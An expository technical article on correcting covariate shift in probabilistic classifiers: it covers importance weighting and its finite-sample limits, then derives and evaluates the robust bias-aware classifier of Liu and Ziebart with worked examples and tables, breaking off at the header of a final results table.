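# Weighting features at test time to correct covariate shift in classifiers, and where it is unreliable

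## Covariate shift and the correction by weighting training data

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "side effect" or "no side effect" to a patient's record. Developers fit it to examples with known labels and then use it on new inputs. The standard theory assumes that both sets of inputs come from the same distribution, but in practice they often do not. Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of input variables, or covariates, differs between training and use while the probability of each label, given the input, stays the same. The usual correction gives more weight during training to the kinds of examples that will be common in use. Liu and Ziebart later proposed, in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014), changing the prediction formula instead, so that the classifier is less confident on inputs that are rarer in training than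 in use.

*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) gives the example of a hospital that wants to predict the side effects of a treatment. Its only labelled examples are patients who received the treatment, and doctors do not assign treatments at random. Suppose they favoured younger patients. The training data then contain few older people, although the hospital will use the classifier on patients of all ages. This is covariate shift if a patient of a given age and medical history has the same risk of side effects in the training data as among the patients the classifier is used on. In symbols, the training inputs follow a training distribution p_tr(x) and the inputs in use follow a different test distribution p_te(x), but the conditional distribution p(y|x) of the label y given the input x is the same in both.

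That last condition is an assumption, and it can fail without being noticed. Zadrozny points out that x must include every variable the doctors used to choose patients, even one with no direct bearing on side effects. Arthur Gretton and his co-authors describe a failure in breast screening in their chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues). Most women in the screening programme have attended in the preceding three years, so the sample contains very few cases of the disease. Its labels are unrepresentative as well as its ages, and weighting by age alone would not correct the labels.

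Cases closer to pure covariate shift are common. The signals from a brain-computer interface drift as the subject tires. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 3* (2024), on distribution shift, includes a vision system trained on daytime driving and then used at night. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (Hou and Xia, 2026) mentions general-purpose language models used in medicine and law, where the prompts look little like their training text.

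### Probabilities, log loss and calibration

A probabilistic classifier gives a probability for each label instead of a bare verdict. The standard example is logistic regression, which for two labels, 0 and 1, has the form

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₖxₖ))).

Here x₁ to xₖ are the measured properties of the input, and fitting the model means choosing the parameters θ. The sum θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₖxₖ is the score. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of 6 gives 0.998. Because the score is linear in x, it usually keeps growing in magnitude as an input moves away from the boundary between the labels, so the probability approaches 0 or 1 even where there are few or no training examples.

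Log loss measures how good such probabilities are. For a single example, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. With logarithms in base 2, the unit is the bit, and a uniform guess between two labels has a loss of 1 bit. A probability of 0.9 on the true label gives a loss of 0.15 bits, while a probability of 0.01, where the classifier is 99% sure of the wrong answer, gives 6.6 bits. Because confident errors add so much loss, a classifier can be right most of the time and still have a higher average log loss than uniform guessing. If the true probability of a label is p, the expected log loss is lowest when the classifier reports p.

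The confidence of a prediction is the probability of the label that the classifier ranks highest. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the labels are correct. For example, label 1 should be correct for 80% of the inputs to which the classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.8. A calibrated classifier can still be useless. If half of all labels are 1, a classifier that gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help the user tell which inputs have label 1.

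Calibration also depends on the distribution of inputs. Suppose a classifier reports 0.8 for two groups of patients whose true rates are 0.9 and 0.7. If the groups are equally common, the true rate averages 0.8 and the classifier is calibrated. If the second group makes up 90% of patients when the classifier is used, the average falls to 0.72. Covariate shift can therefore make a classifier overconfident even when the true rate within each group stays the same.

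### The weighting identity

Developers usually fit a probabilistic classifier by minimizing its average log loss over the training examples. That average estimates the expected loss under the training distribution, E_tr. What matters to the user is the expected loss under the test distribution, E_te, and for test inputs there are no labels. A short piece of algebra connects the two. For any function g of an input and its label, such as the loss,

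E_te[g(x, y)] = Σ p_te(x) p(y|x) g(x, y)

= Σ p_tr(x) p(y|x) · (p_te(x) / p_tr(x)) · g(x, y)

= E_tr[β(x) g(x, y)], with β(x) = p_te(x) / p_tr(x).

The sums run over all pairs of input and label, and become integrals for continuous inputs. The second line multiplies and divides by p_tr(x). The derivation uses the covariate shift assumption by keeping the conditional p(y|x) the same throughout. Setting g to 1 shows that the weights β average 1 over the training distribution.

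Importance weighting applies this identity to data by multiplying the loss on each training example by its training weight β(x) and minimizing the average. In the hospital case, the few older patients count for more and the many younger ones for less. Developers rarely know the density ratio in advance, so they have to estimate it, usually from unlabelled training and test inputs.

Dividing by p_tr(x) requires that any input that can occur at test time can also occur in training. Formally, the support of the training distribution must contain that of the test distribution. If doctors never gave the treatment to anyone over 80, the training data contain no examples from that age group to weight. Gretton and his co-authors note that the test loss could then differ from the weighted training loss by an arbitrary amount, since the data contain no information about the missing region.

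Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that whether the weights help depends on whether the model is well specified, meaning that some choice of parameters reproduces the true p(y|x). If the model is misspecified, the density ratio is the best weight with enough data. For example, when a straight line is fitted to a curve, the best line depends on where the inputs lie, and the weights fit the line to the part of the curve where the test inputs are. If the model is well specified, uniform weights are best with enough data, and importance weighting only adds noise. For samples of moderate size, the best weights lie between uniform weights and the density ratio, and Shimodaira derived a criterion for choosing them.

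Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* why a well-specified model can do without weights. At each input x, the expected log loss of any parameters θ exceeds that of the true parameters by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predicted distributions, which is never negative. The true parameters therefore minimize expected loss at every x, and so also on average under any distribution of inputs.

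Zadrozny derived the same weights by considering how the training data are selected. Let s = 1 mean that an example entered the training set, and suppose that s depends only on the input x. By Bayes' rule, the training distribution is p_te(x) P(s=1|x) / P(s=1), so the density ratio equals P(s=1) / P(s=1|x), which is the overall chance of selection divided by the chance for input x. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are older, and 10% of the older patients and 50% of the younger ones received the treatment. The overall rate is 30%, so each older patient in the training data gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 and each younger one gets 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

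Zadrozny also tested the harm from uncorrected selection on the public Adult census dataset by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set. For logistic regression, the gap in error rate between biased and unbiased training sets shrank as the sets grew. For naive Bayes, a simpler classifier that treats the input variables as independent given the label, the error rate under biased selection rose with more data. Zadrozny concluded that selection bias does not affect logistic regression in the limit of large samples. That is too strong as a general rule, since Shimodaira's result requires the model to be well specified, and a linear score seldom describes real data exactly. In Hou and Xia's more careful account of the present understanding, estimating the test loss without bias generally requires the weights, but finding the best predictor may not.

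### What happens with finite data

The identity concerns expectations. A developer has n examples, and a handful of them can carry much of the weight. A one-dimensional case shows how quickly this happens. Let the training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the test inputs follow the same distribution moved to mean 1. The ratio of the two densities is

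β(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(x − 1/2).

An example at x = 0 has a weight of 0.61, one at x = 1 has a weight of 1.65, and one at x = 3 has a weight of 12.2.

| Input range | Training weight β(x) | Share of training examples | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | under 0.61 | 50% | 15.9% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.61 to 1.65 | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| 1 to 2 | 1.65 to 4.48 | 13.6% | 34.1% |
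| 2 to 3 | 4.48 to 12.2 | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| above 3 | over 12.2 | 0.1% | 2.3% |

In a training set of 100, two or three examples should lie above 2, and together they should carry about 16% of the weight. But one sample may contain none and another five, so the fitted model varies from sample to sample.

The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. Suppose the losses on individual examples vary independently of their weights β, with variance σ². A weighted average of n losses has variance σ² Σβ² / (Σβ)², and a plain average of m losses has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when m = (Σβ)² / Σβ², which is the effective sample size. Since the weights average about 1, this is close to n² / Σβ², the form that Gretton and his co-authors give. For large n, it is approximately n divided by the second moment of the weights, E_tr[β²]. In the example, the second moment is E_tr[exp(2x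 − 1)] = e, or about 2.72, so the effective sample size is about 37% of n.

That is a mild shift. When the two means are two standard deviations apart, the second moment of the weights is e⁴, or about 55, and a thousand weighted examples give only as much precision as about 18 unweighted ones. Extra input variables have a similar effect, because the second moments of independent variables multiply. If ten independent variables each shift by one standard deviation, the second moment is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so 22,000 weighted examples give about as much precision as a single unweighted one.

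Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), showed that the same quantity governs what anyone can guarantee about the method. Write d₂ for the second moment, and take a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate. If no weight exceeds M, then for any one classifier, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ weighted training loss + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 d₂ log(1/δ) / n).

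The final term depends on the amount of data only through n/d₂, the effective sample size. In the example above no such M exists, because exp(x − 1/2) grows without limit. Cortes and colleagues proved a separate bound for unbounded weights that requires only a finite d₂. Its margin shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that for bounded weights, under some further conditions, the gap between weighted training loss and test loss reaches √((d₂ − 1) / 4n) with a fixed positive probability, so a tighter proof could not remove the dependence on d₂. These results assume the weights are known, and they do not directly cover log loss, because it has no upper limit.

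For two normal distributions, the weights have a finite second moment only if the standard deviation of the training inputs exceeds about 0.71 times that of the test inputs. Cortes and colleagues tested ratios above and below this threshold on a two-dimensional problem in which each distribution was a mixture of two normals. The support condition held in both cases. At a ratio of 0.75, the error fell fairly quickly as the training set grew. At 0.3, it varied widely from run to run and was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples, no better than guessing between two labels.

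Capping the largest weights is the common remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the problem with ratio 0.75, Cortes and colleagues found that capping had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, when it made performance worse. Averaging the weights within groups of similar size worked better than using the raw weights. Hou and Xia, however, show a regression problem in which capping makes the estimates considerably more stable. Capping reduces variance but adds bias, and which matters more depends on whether the heavily weighted examples carry information needed to fit the model.

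### Confidence where examples are scarce

Another problem, which even good weights do not fix, is that the classifier's confidence at an input does not depend on how many training examples were nearby. The weights affect only the choice of θ during fitting. Once θ is fixed, predictions use the ordinary logistic regression formula.

If the weighted fit in the earlier example with two normal distributions gives a score of 2x, the score at x = 3 is 6 and the model gives label 1 a probability of 0.998. A training set of 500 has roughly an even chance of containing no example above 3, while 500 test inputs will contain about 11. The model's confidence is justified if the pattern in the middle of the data continues outwards. But if both labels are equally likely at x = 3, the expected log loss there is about 4.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a classifier that gives each label a probability of 0.5.

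Liu and Ziebart found losses of this kind on real data. They took 50 deliberately skewed training samples from each of four public datasets and measured the log loss of weighted logistic regression on unskewed samples. On three of the datasets, the average loss was significantly worse than the 1 bit of a uniform guess, even with heavy regularization, a penalty on large parameters that pulls predictions towards 0.5. On the fourth, Nursery, the pattern in the training region also held in the test data, and the weighted model predicted well. Poor weights may explain some of the high losses, since Liu and Ziebart used rough estimates of both densities.

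Their diagnosis, though, does not depend on the quality of the weights. The edges of the training distribution contain so few examples that changing their labels would barely affect any average a developer can measure on the training data. If a classifier is nearly certain there, its certainty comes from the shape of the logistic curve.

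## The 2014 classifier that puts the density ratio in its prediction formula

Liu and Ziebart based their robust bias-aware (RBA) classifier on the fact that training averages, such as the share of patients who had side effects, are easy to estimate but reveal little about the labels of rare inputs. They require it to match a chosen set of these averages, assume nothing else about how labels depend on inputs, and choose the predictions that perform best in the worst case those averages allow. The classifier has the same form as logistic regression, except that it multiplies each input's score by a density ratio.

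### A game between a predictor and an adversary

The derivation uses a game between two imaginary players. The predictor chooses a probability P(y|x) for every label y and input x. The adversary then chooses the label probabilities Q(y|x) that count as the truth. The predictor wants a low expected log loss on the test distribution, and the adversary wants a high one:

loss = −Σ p_te(x) Q(y|x) log P(y|x).

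The sum runs over all pairs of input and label, and the logarithms in the derivation are natural ones.

An adversary with a free choice would make the game pointless. Whichever label the predictor favoured, the adversary would make the other one true, and the predictor could do no better than a uniform guess everywhere. The training data therefore have to limit the adversary. The developer picks a feature function f(x, y), a vector of quantities computed from an input and its label, and the adversary must reproduce its training average c:

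Σ p_tr(x) Q(y|x) f(x, y) = c, with c = E_tr[f(x, y)].

With two labels, a common choice is f(x, y) = (1, x₁, …, xₖ) when y = 1 and a vector of zeros when y = 0. In the hospital case, the first entry of c is the share of treated patients who had side effects. If x₁ is age, the second entry is the average age over all treated patients, with age counted as zero for those without side effects. The adversary may choose any rate of side effects for any group of patients, as long as the resulting averages equal c.

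The loss weights inputs by their test probability, while the constraint weights them by their training probability. The adversary can therefore increase the loss most on inputs that are common in the test distribution but rare in training, because changing their labels hardly moves the training averages.

Earlier minimax methods for covariate shift let the adversary choose the distribution of test inputs. Liu and Ziebart take that distribution as given, because a developer with plenty of unlabelled data can often estimate it, and let the adversary choose only the labels.

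### From the game to maximum entropy

Solving the game directly would require checking every possible prediction rule against every possible reply. A short argument in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) reduces this to a single maximization.

Suppose that the adversary has to move first. Log loss is lowest when the predictor reports the true probabilities, so the predictor answers with P = Q. The loss is then the entropy of Q on the test distribution,

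H_te(Q) = −Σ p_te(x) Q(y|x) log Q(y|x).

Entropy measures uncertainty. With two labels, it is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. An adversary who moves first therefore picks the rule with the highest entropy on test inputs among all rules that match the training averages.

Grünwald and Dawid show that, under very general conditions, the order of play makes no difference if the adversary's options form a convex set, meaning a mixture of two permitted rules is also permitted. The set is convex here because the feature averages are linear in Q, so the predictor who moves first should report the same maximum-entropy rule. This rule is the RBA classifier, which is as uncertain as possible on the test distribution while matching the feature averages on the training distribution.

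The mathematics doesn't show whether anyone should plan for the worst case. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on this, and they caution that minimax methods have their own problems.

### Where the density ratio comes from

The prediction formula follows from maximizing H_te(Q) under the constraints. The standard technique introduces a Lagrange multiplier, a kind of price, for each constraint. Let the vector θ hold the multipliers for the feature averages, and let μ(x) be the multiplier that makes the probabilities at input x sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(y|x) to zero gives

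−p_te(x) (log Q(y|x) + 1) + p_tr(x) θ·f(x, y) + μ(x) = 0.

The entropy term carries the test density and the constraint term carries the training density. Dividing by p_te(x) leaves

log Q(y|x) = (p_tr(x) / p_te(x)) θ·f(x, y) + a term that does not depend on y.

Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the solution is

P(y|x) = exp(α(x) θ·f(x, y)) / Z(x), with α(x) = p_tr(x) / p_te(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all labels. The ratio α(x) is the test weight, and it is the inverse of the training weight β(x) from importance weighting. For two labels and the feature function above, the formula becomes

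P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(x)(θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₖxₖ))).

This is logistic regression with the score multiplied by α(x), so a small α pulls the probability towards 0.5 and a large one pushes it towards 0 or 1. If the training and test distributions are the same, α is 1 everywhere and the RBA classifier is ordinary logistic regression.

The formula also shows how the worst-case guarantee works. Suppose that the true labels follow some permitted rule Q. The expected test loss of the RBA predictions is

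E_te[log Z(x)] − θ·Σ p_te(x) α(x) Q(y|x) f(x, y) = E_te[log Z(x)] − θ·c,

because p_te(x) α(x) equals p_tr(x), and every permitted rule has the training average c. The details of Q have dropped out. The RBA classifier has the same expected test loss under every rule that the adversary could pick, a property that Grünwald and Dawid call being an equalizer. The RBA predictions are themselves one of the permitted rules, so this common loss equals their own entropy. No other predictor can guarantee less, since an adversary who plays the RBA rule can hold any predictor to at least that entropy.

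A developer can therefore calculate the expected loss from the predictions, without test labels. *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* (Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart, 2015) proves a version for training averages that match only approximately. If the true rule is among those permitted, the entropy of the RBA predictions is an upper bound on their expected test log loss. When the developer sets the tolerance from a bound on sampling error, the result holds with the corresponding probability. It also requires correct densities, and Liu and colleagues warn that it fails for actual test inputs if the developer has misestimated the test distribution.

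### Fitting the parameters without test labels

What remains is to find θ. The right θ makes the feature averages match, and it is also the one that minimizes the expected test log loss of the formula. The second description seems to call for labelled test data. The gradient of the loss shows why it doesn't:

∇ E_te[−log P(y|x)] = Σ p_te(x) α(x) [Σ_y P(y|x) f(x, y) − Σ_y p(y|x) f(x, y)]

= Σ p_tr(x) [Σ_y P(y|x) f(x, y) − Σ_y p(y|x) f(x, y)]

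= Σ p_tr(x) Σ_y P(y|x) f(x, y) − c.

Differentiating the loss brings the factor α(x) out of the exponent, and α(x) then cancels the test density and puts the training density in its place. The gradient's two terms are therefore averages over the training distribution, one using the classifier's predictions and the other using the true labels. An unweighted average over the training examples estimates each of them. The developer still needs the density ratio at every training input, because P(y|x) contains it.

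*Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) describes the essential difference between RBA and importance weighting. Importance weighting uses a weighted sample to approximate the test loss, then minimizes that approximation. RBA approximates only the gradient, using an unweighted sample, so a few heavily weighted examples cannot dominate the estimate. However, RBA looks for the best θ among formulas that have α(x) in the exponent, and these may not include the true p(y|x), even when ordinary logistic regression would.

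*Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) points out that the cancellation requires every input that can occur in training to be possible at test time too. Otherwise the denominator of α(x) is zero for some inputs. Importance weighting needs the reverse, that every possible test input can occur in training. RBA does not need this second condition, because its formula gives a uniform prediction wherever the training density is zero.

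Liu and Ziebart fit the classifier by gradient descent, in these steps:

1. Estimate α(x) at each training input, compute the average c of the features over the labelled training examples, and set θ to zero.
2. For each training input and each possible label, compute α(x) θ·f(x, y). Exponentiate and normalize these values to get P(y|x).
3. Average the features over the training inputs, using the probabilities from step 2 in place of the true labels, and subtract the result from c.
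4. Move θ a small step in the direction of this difference, and return to step 2 until the difference is close to zero.

To classify a new input x, the developer computes α(x) and applies the formula. The loss is convex in θ, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. The procedure doesn't need to compute the loss itself.

In practice, c is only an estimate. A share of 0.8 measured on 500 examples has a standard error of about 0.018, so forcing the classifier to match it exactly would fit noise. Liu and Ziebart therefore let the averages differ by a small tolerance, which has the same effect as penalizing the size of θ. They argue that known bounds on the sampling error of an average can set this penalty, whereas importance weighting has no comparable rule because its error depends on how well the sample represents the test data. Step 4 of the 2014 pseudocode adds the gradient of the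 penalty, but the paper's own objective requires subtracting it. The 2015 paper on active learning by Liu and colleagues has the correct sign.

Segovia-Martín and colleagues call α the test weight to emphasize the symmetry with importance weighting, but they note that RBA uses it to weight the features in training as well as in testing. Training an ordinary classifier and then multiplying its scores by α gives a different and usually worse result, as a small example shows.

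### A worked example with two cells

Suppose that inputs fall into just two cells, A and B. Most training examples come from A, while most test inputs come from B.

| Cell | Training share | Test share | Test weight α | Training weight β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 8 |

The labels are "+" and "−", and the only feature is the label itself, so f is 1 for "+" and 0 for "−". The classifier has to match only the overall share of "+" in training. We assume for now that the developer knows this share exactly.

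Let the true chance of "+" be 0.8 in both cells. The training share is then 0.8, and plain logistic regression, which has only a constant to fit, predicts 0.8 everywhere. RBA must solve

0.9 / (1 + exp(−4.5θ)) + 0.1 / (1 + exp(−0.125θ)) = 0.8.

The algorithm starts at θ = 0, where both predictions are 0.5, which is 0.3 below the training share. With a step size of 1, θ moves to 0.3. The predictions become 0.79 in A and 0.51 in B, and their average over the training data rises to 0.77. After a few more steps, θ settles at about 0.356, with predictions of 0.83 in A and 0.51 in B.

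If the true chance in B is 0.2 instead, the training share drops only to 0.74, because B supplies a tenth of the examples.

| True chance of "+" in A and B | Classifier | Prediction in A | Prediction in B | Test log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | RBA | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
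| 0.8 and 0.2 | RBA | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.96 |

RBA predicts almost the same thing in both situations. It meets the training constraint by making confident predictions in A, where few test inputs lie, and its predictions in B stay close to uniform. As a result, its loss is 0.21 bits per test input higher than logistic regression's when the pattern in A extends to B, and half a bit lower when the pattern reverses.

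A training share of 0.8 is compatible with any chance of "+" in B, from 0 to 1, if the chance in A shifts slightly to compensate. Because of the equalizer property, RBA has a test loss of 0.93 bits over that whole range. The loss of logistic regression runs from 0.41 bits, if every example in B is "+", to 1.97 bits, if none is. Logistic regression does better only when the chance of "+" in B is above about 0.67. Whether RBA is the wiser choice therefore depends on how plausible it is that B resembles A, which cannot be judged from a single training average.

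In the same example, applying α to a classifier only after training gives poor predictions. Logistic regression predicts 0.8 from a score of 1.39. Multiplying that score by α gives a probability of 0.998 in A and 0.54 in B. These predictions imply a training share of 0.95, when the true share is 0.8, and their test loss is 1.10 bits, worse than a uniform guess. RBA avoids this because its fitting procedure accounts for the factor of 4.5 in A and so produces a much smaller θ.

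More training data would not make RBA more confident in this example. With 10,000 training examples, about 1,000 would come from B, more than enough to tell a rate of 0.8 from a rate of 0.2, but RBA would still predict 0.51 in B because the only feature is the overall share of "+". A second feature that counted "+" labels in B alone would constrain the rate there, and with exact averages RBA would then predict both cells correctly. In logistic regression, the features determine how a pattern extends to new inputs, while in RBA they limit how much uncertainty the adversary can place on the test distribution. Liu and Ziebart illustrate this on artificial data with two input variables, where adding squares and products of the variables to the features made RBA's predictions more certain in the regions where test inputs were dense.

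### Importance weighting as a special case

The game also yields importance weighting if the developer is willing to assume more. The weighting identity says that E_tr[β(x) f(x, y)] equals the average of f on the test distribution. Suppose that the developer computes this weighted average from the training sample, calls it c′, and requires the adversary to match it on the test distribution:

Σ p_te(x) Q(y|x) f(x, y) = c′.

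The entropy and the constraint now both carry the test density. Dividing by p_te(x) makes the ratio in front of θ·f(x, y) equal to 1, so the solution is the ordinary logistic formula. The gradient of the loss becomes the average of the predicted features on the test distribution minus c′. If the developer estimates that average from training examples weighted by β(x), the result is the gradient of the importance-weighted log loss. Liu and Ziebart proved this equivalence in the 2014 paper.

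RBA assumes that feature averages from the training sample are reliable only for the training distribution, whereas importance weighting assumes that reweighting the sample also gives reliable averages for the test distribution. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) describes RBA as the most conservative member of this family of methods and importance weighting as the most aggressive. A developer can also choose an input distribution between the training and test distributions, called a generalization distribution, and assume that the averages carry over to it.

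In the two-cell example, the stronger assumption gives importance weighting a lower loss than RBA when the averages are exact, whether the chance of "+" in cell B is 0.8 or 0.2. If it is 0.8, as in cell A, importance weighting predicts 0.8 in both cells and has a loss of 0.72 bits, the same as logistic regression. If it is 0.2, the weighted share of "+" is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so importance weighting predicts 0.32 in both cells and has a loss of 0.90 bits.

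The results change with a finite sample, such as 50 training examples with 45 from A, of which 36 are "+", and 5 from B, where the true chance of "+" is 0.2. The most likely number of "+" labels among the five is one, which again gives a prediction of 0.32. But each of the five has a weight of 8, so if three happen to be "+", the prediction doubles to 0.64 and the loss rises to 1.21 bits. The same three labels move the RBA prediction in A from 0.77 to 0.81 and leave its loss at 0.96 bits. Averaged over all possible outcomes for the five labels, importance weighting has a loss of 0.98 bits, slightly more than RBA. If the true chance in B is 0.8, however, importance weighting still has the lower loss, at 0.84 bits against 0.93. The case for RBA is strongest when the important region has few examples and their labels differ from the pattern elsewhere.

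### The 2014 experiments

Liu and Ziebart also ran RBA and plain logistic regression on the skewed samples that had defeated importance weighting on three of four datasets. The datasets come from the UCI repository, a public collection used for testing learning methods, and Liu and Ziebart turned each into a problem with two labels:

- Mushroom has 8,124 examples, and the classifier has to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones.
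- Car has 1,728 examples of cars rated as acceptable or not.
- Tic-tac-toe has 958 board positions, in which "X" has either won or not.
- Nursery has 12,960 applications for nursery school places, recommended or not.

They drew the 50 training samples for each dataset by giving every example a random chance of selection that was independent of its label given its input. All three classifiers used the same features, built from each input variable and its square, with no products of different variables.

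The published paper shows the average losses only in a chart, but Liu and Ziebart had given the numbers in their reply to the conference reviewers. A uniform guess would have a loss of 1 bit.

| Classifier | Mushroom | Car | Tic-tac-toe | Nursery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.90 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 0.40 |
| Importance weighting | 2.98 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| RBA | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.61 |

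RBA beat the uniform guess by a statistically significant margin on all four datasets. Plain and importance-weighted logistic regression both failed to beat it on the same three datasets, but did clearly better than RBA on the fourth, Nursery. Their results tended to vary more from sample to sample than RBA's. On Car, importance weighting beat RBA on some of the 50 samples but had a much higher loss on many others.

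One reviewer observed that RBA was in most cases only marginally better than a uniform guess, and asked whether the artificial shifts had made the tasks too hard. RBA was indeed close to a uniform guess on two datasets. Its loss of 0.95 bits on Mushroom is what a classifier would have if it always gave the true label a probability of 0.52, and the equivalent probability on Car is 0.58. Liu and Ziebart replied that even a small gain over the uniform guess is hard to achieve on tasks where the other methods do worse than it, and that real systems need predictors that signal when they are uncertain. Both points are fair. On Mushroom and Tic-tac-toe, RBA was useful mainly because it avoided confident errors, and its predictions gave little information about which label was correct.

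The size of RBA's lead also depends on how its rivals were tuned. Without heavy regularization, logistic regression and importance weighting often had extremely high losses, whereas RBA needed only a mild penalty based on sampling error. Liu and Ziebart say that they reported the rivals at their best setting, which a developer could not identify without test labels. The paper acknowledges that a large enough penalty drives every parameter to zero and gives any of these classifiers a loss of exactly 1 bit. Since the rivals' losses stayed above 1 bit on three datasets, either the penalties tried were not large enough or one setting was used for datasets that needed different ones. A developer who suspected a severe shift could have come within 0.05 bits of RBA's results on Mushroom and Tic-tac-toe by ignoring the inputs.

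Liu and Ziebart also bounded the density ratios to limit the damage from errors in their rough density estimates. The classifier they tested therefore had a limit, absent from the one they derived, on how far α could raise or lower its confidence. The experiments do not separate the effect of the formula from the effect of that limit.

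## How the density ratio changes confidence, and what it cannot detect

The test weight α(x) multiplies the score of every input, so its effect on a single prediction is easy to calculate. Take the two normal distributions used earlier, with training inputs centred on 0, test inputs centred on 1, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The test weight is then

α(x) = exp(1/2 − x).

Suppose the score is 2x, so that positive inputs favour "+" and negative inputs favour "−". Fitting the RBA classifier to data would generally give other parameters, but fixing the score lets us see the effect of α alone.

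| Input x | α(x) | Favoured label | Its probability without α | Its probability with α | Loss if it is wrong, without α (bits) | Loss if it is wrong, with α (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | + | 0.998 | 0.62 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.61 | + | 0.88 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | + | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| −1 | 4.48 | − | 0.88 | 0.9999 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| −5 | 245 | − | 0.99995 | almost exactly 1 | 14.4 | about 3,530 |

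Inputs above x = 0.5 are more common in the test distribution than in training, so α is below 1 and pulls the probability towards 0.5. Beyond x = 1, α shrinks faster than the score grows, so the classifier never gives "+" a probability above 0.77. Below x = 0.5, α is above 1 and pushes the probability towards 0 or 1.

### Confidence follows the ratio, not the training density

The RBA classifier can be confident where training data are scarce, because its confidence depends on the training density relative to the test density. At x = −5, it is almost certain because the test density is 245 times lower than the training density, even though a training set of a million examples would usually contain none below −5. At x = 3, the training density is about 3,000 times higher than at −5, yet the classifier gives "+" a probability of only 0.62. This behavior is commonly misread, and even Segovia-Martín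 and colleagues, whose formulas are correct, write that the classifier makes less confident predictions on test inputs that are less likely in the training distribution.

This happens because the method minimizes the average loss over test inputs. The classifier has to be confident somewhere to match the training averages, and confidence adds least to that loss where test inputs are rare. Only about one test input in a billion falls below −5, so even a loss of thousands of bits there would hardly change the average. A low average loss therefore doesn't make the predicted probability reliable for any one of those inputs.

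The classifier is cautious far from the data when the test distribution is wider than the training distribution. If the test inputs are also centred on 0 but have a standard deviation of 2, α(x) is 2 exp(−3x²/8), which falls towards zero in both directions. At x = −5 the probability of "−" is then 0.5004, so the misreading happens to give the right answer here. If the test distribution is narrower, α grows in both directions, and so does the classifier's confidence.

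Some methods do tie confidence to the training density. *Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2023) multiplies a neural network's scores by an estimate of the training density at the input's internal representation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the example above, multiplying the scores by the training density divided by its peak would give "−" a probability of 0.77 at x = −1 and 0.50 at x = −5. Such a method needs no information about the test distribution, but unlike α(x), it cannot turn an average over test inputs into one over training inputs, which is what makes the ratio useful.

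### The most probable label stays the same

For given parameters, a positive α never changes which label is most probable, because multiplying the scores of all labels at an input by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. With two labels, the probability of "+" exceeds 0.5 exactly when its score is positive, whatever the size of α. Segovia-Martín and colleagues note that a user who wants only a label can therefore classify an input without knowing its test weight.

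The test weight can still affect accuracy through the parameters, because the developer fits them with α in the formula. Suppose inputs take the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often in training, while 80% of test inputs are 2 and the other values make up 10% each. The true chances of "+" are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.93. Logistic regression with a constant and x as features reproduces all three to two decimal places. RBA matches the same averages exactly but predicts almost 0, 0.55 and 0.88. Its confidence is lower at x = 2, where most test inputs lie, and its predictions at the other two values shift to keep the averages matched. It therefore labels x = 1 "+", although "−" is slightly more likely.

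Log loss and accuracy can therefore diverge. In the earlier two-cell example, where the true chance of "+" was 0.8 in cell A and 0.2 in cell B, RBA and importance weighting had similar losses of 0.96 and 0.90 bits. But RBA gives "+" a probability of 0.51 in B, so it labels everything "+" and is right for only 32% of test inputs, while importance weighting labels everything "−" and is right for 68%. RBA's 0.51 is best understood as a sign of uncertainty, which is lost when a user converts the probability into a label.

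The 2017 kernel paper by Liu and colleagues reports measurements on real data. Three of its datasets come from the UCI repository, and the researchers created the shifts in them by selective sampling. The results below are for classifiers that use each input variable directly, without kernels.

| Dataset | Number of labels | Log loss, logistic regression (bits) | Log loss, RBA (bits) | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, RBA |
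|---|---|---|---|---|---|
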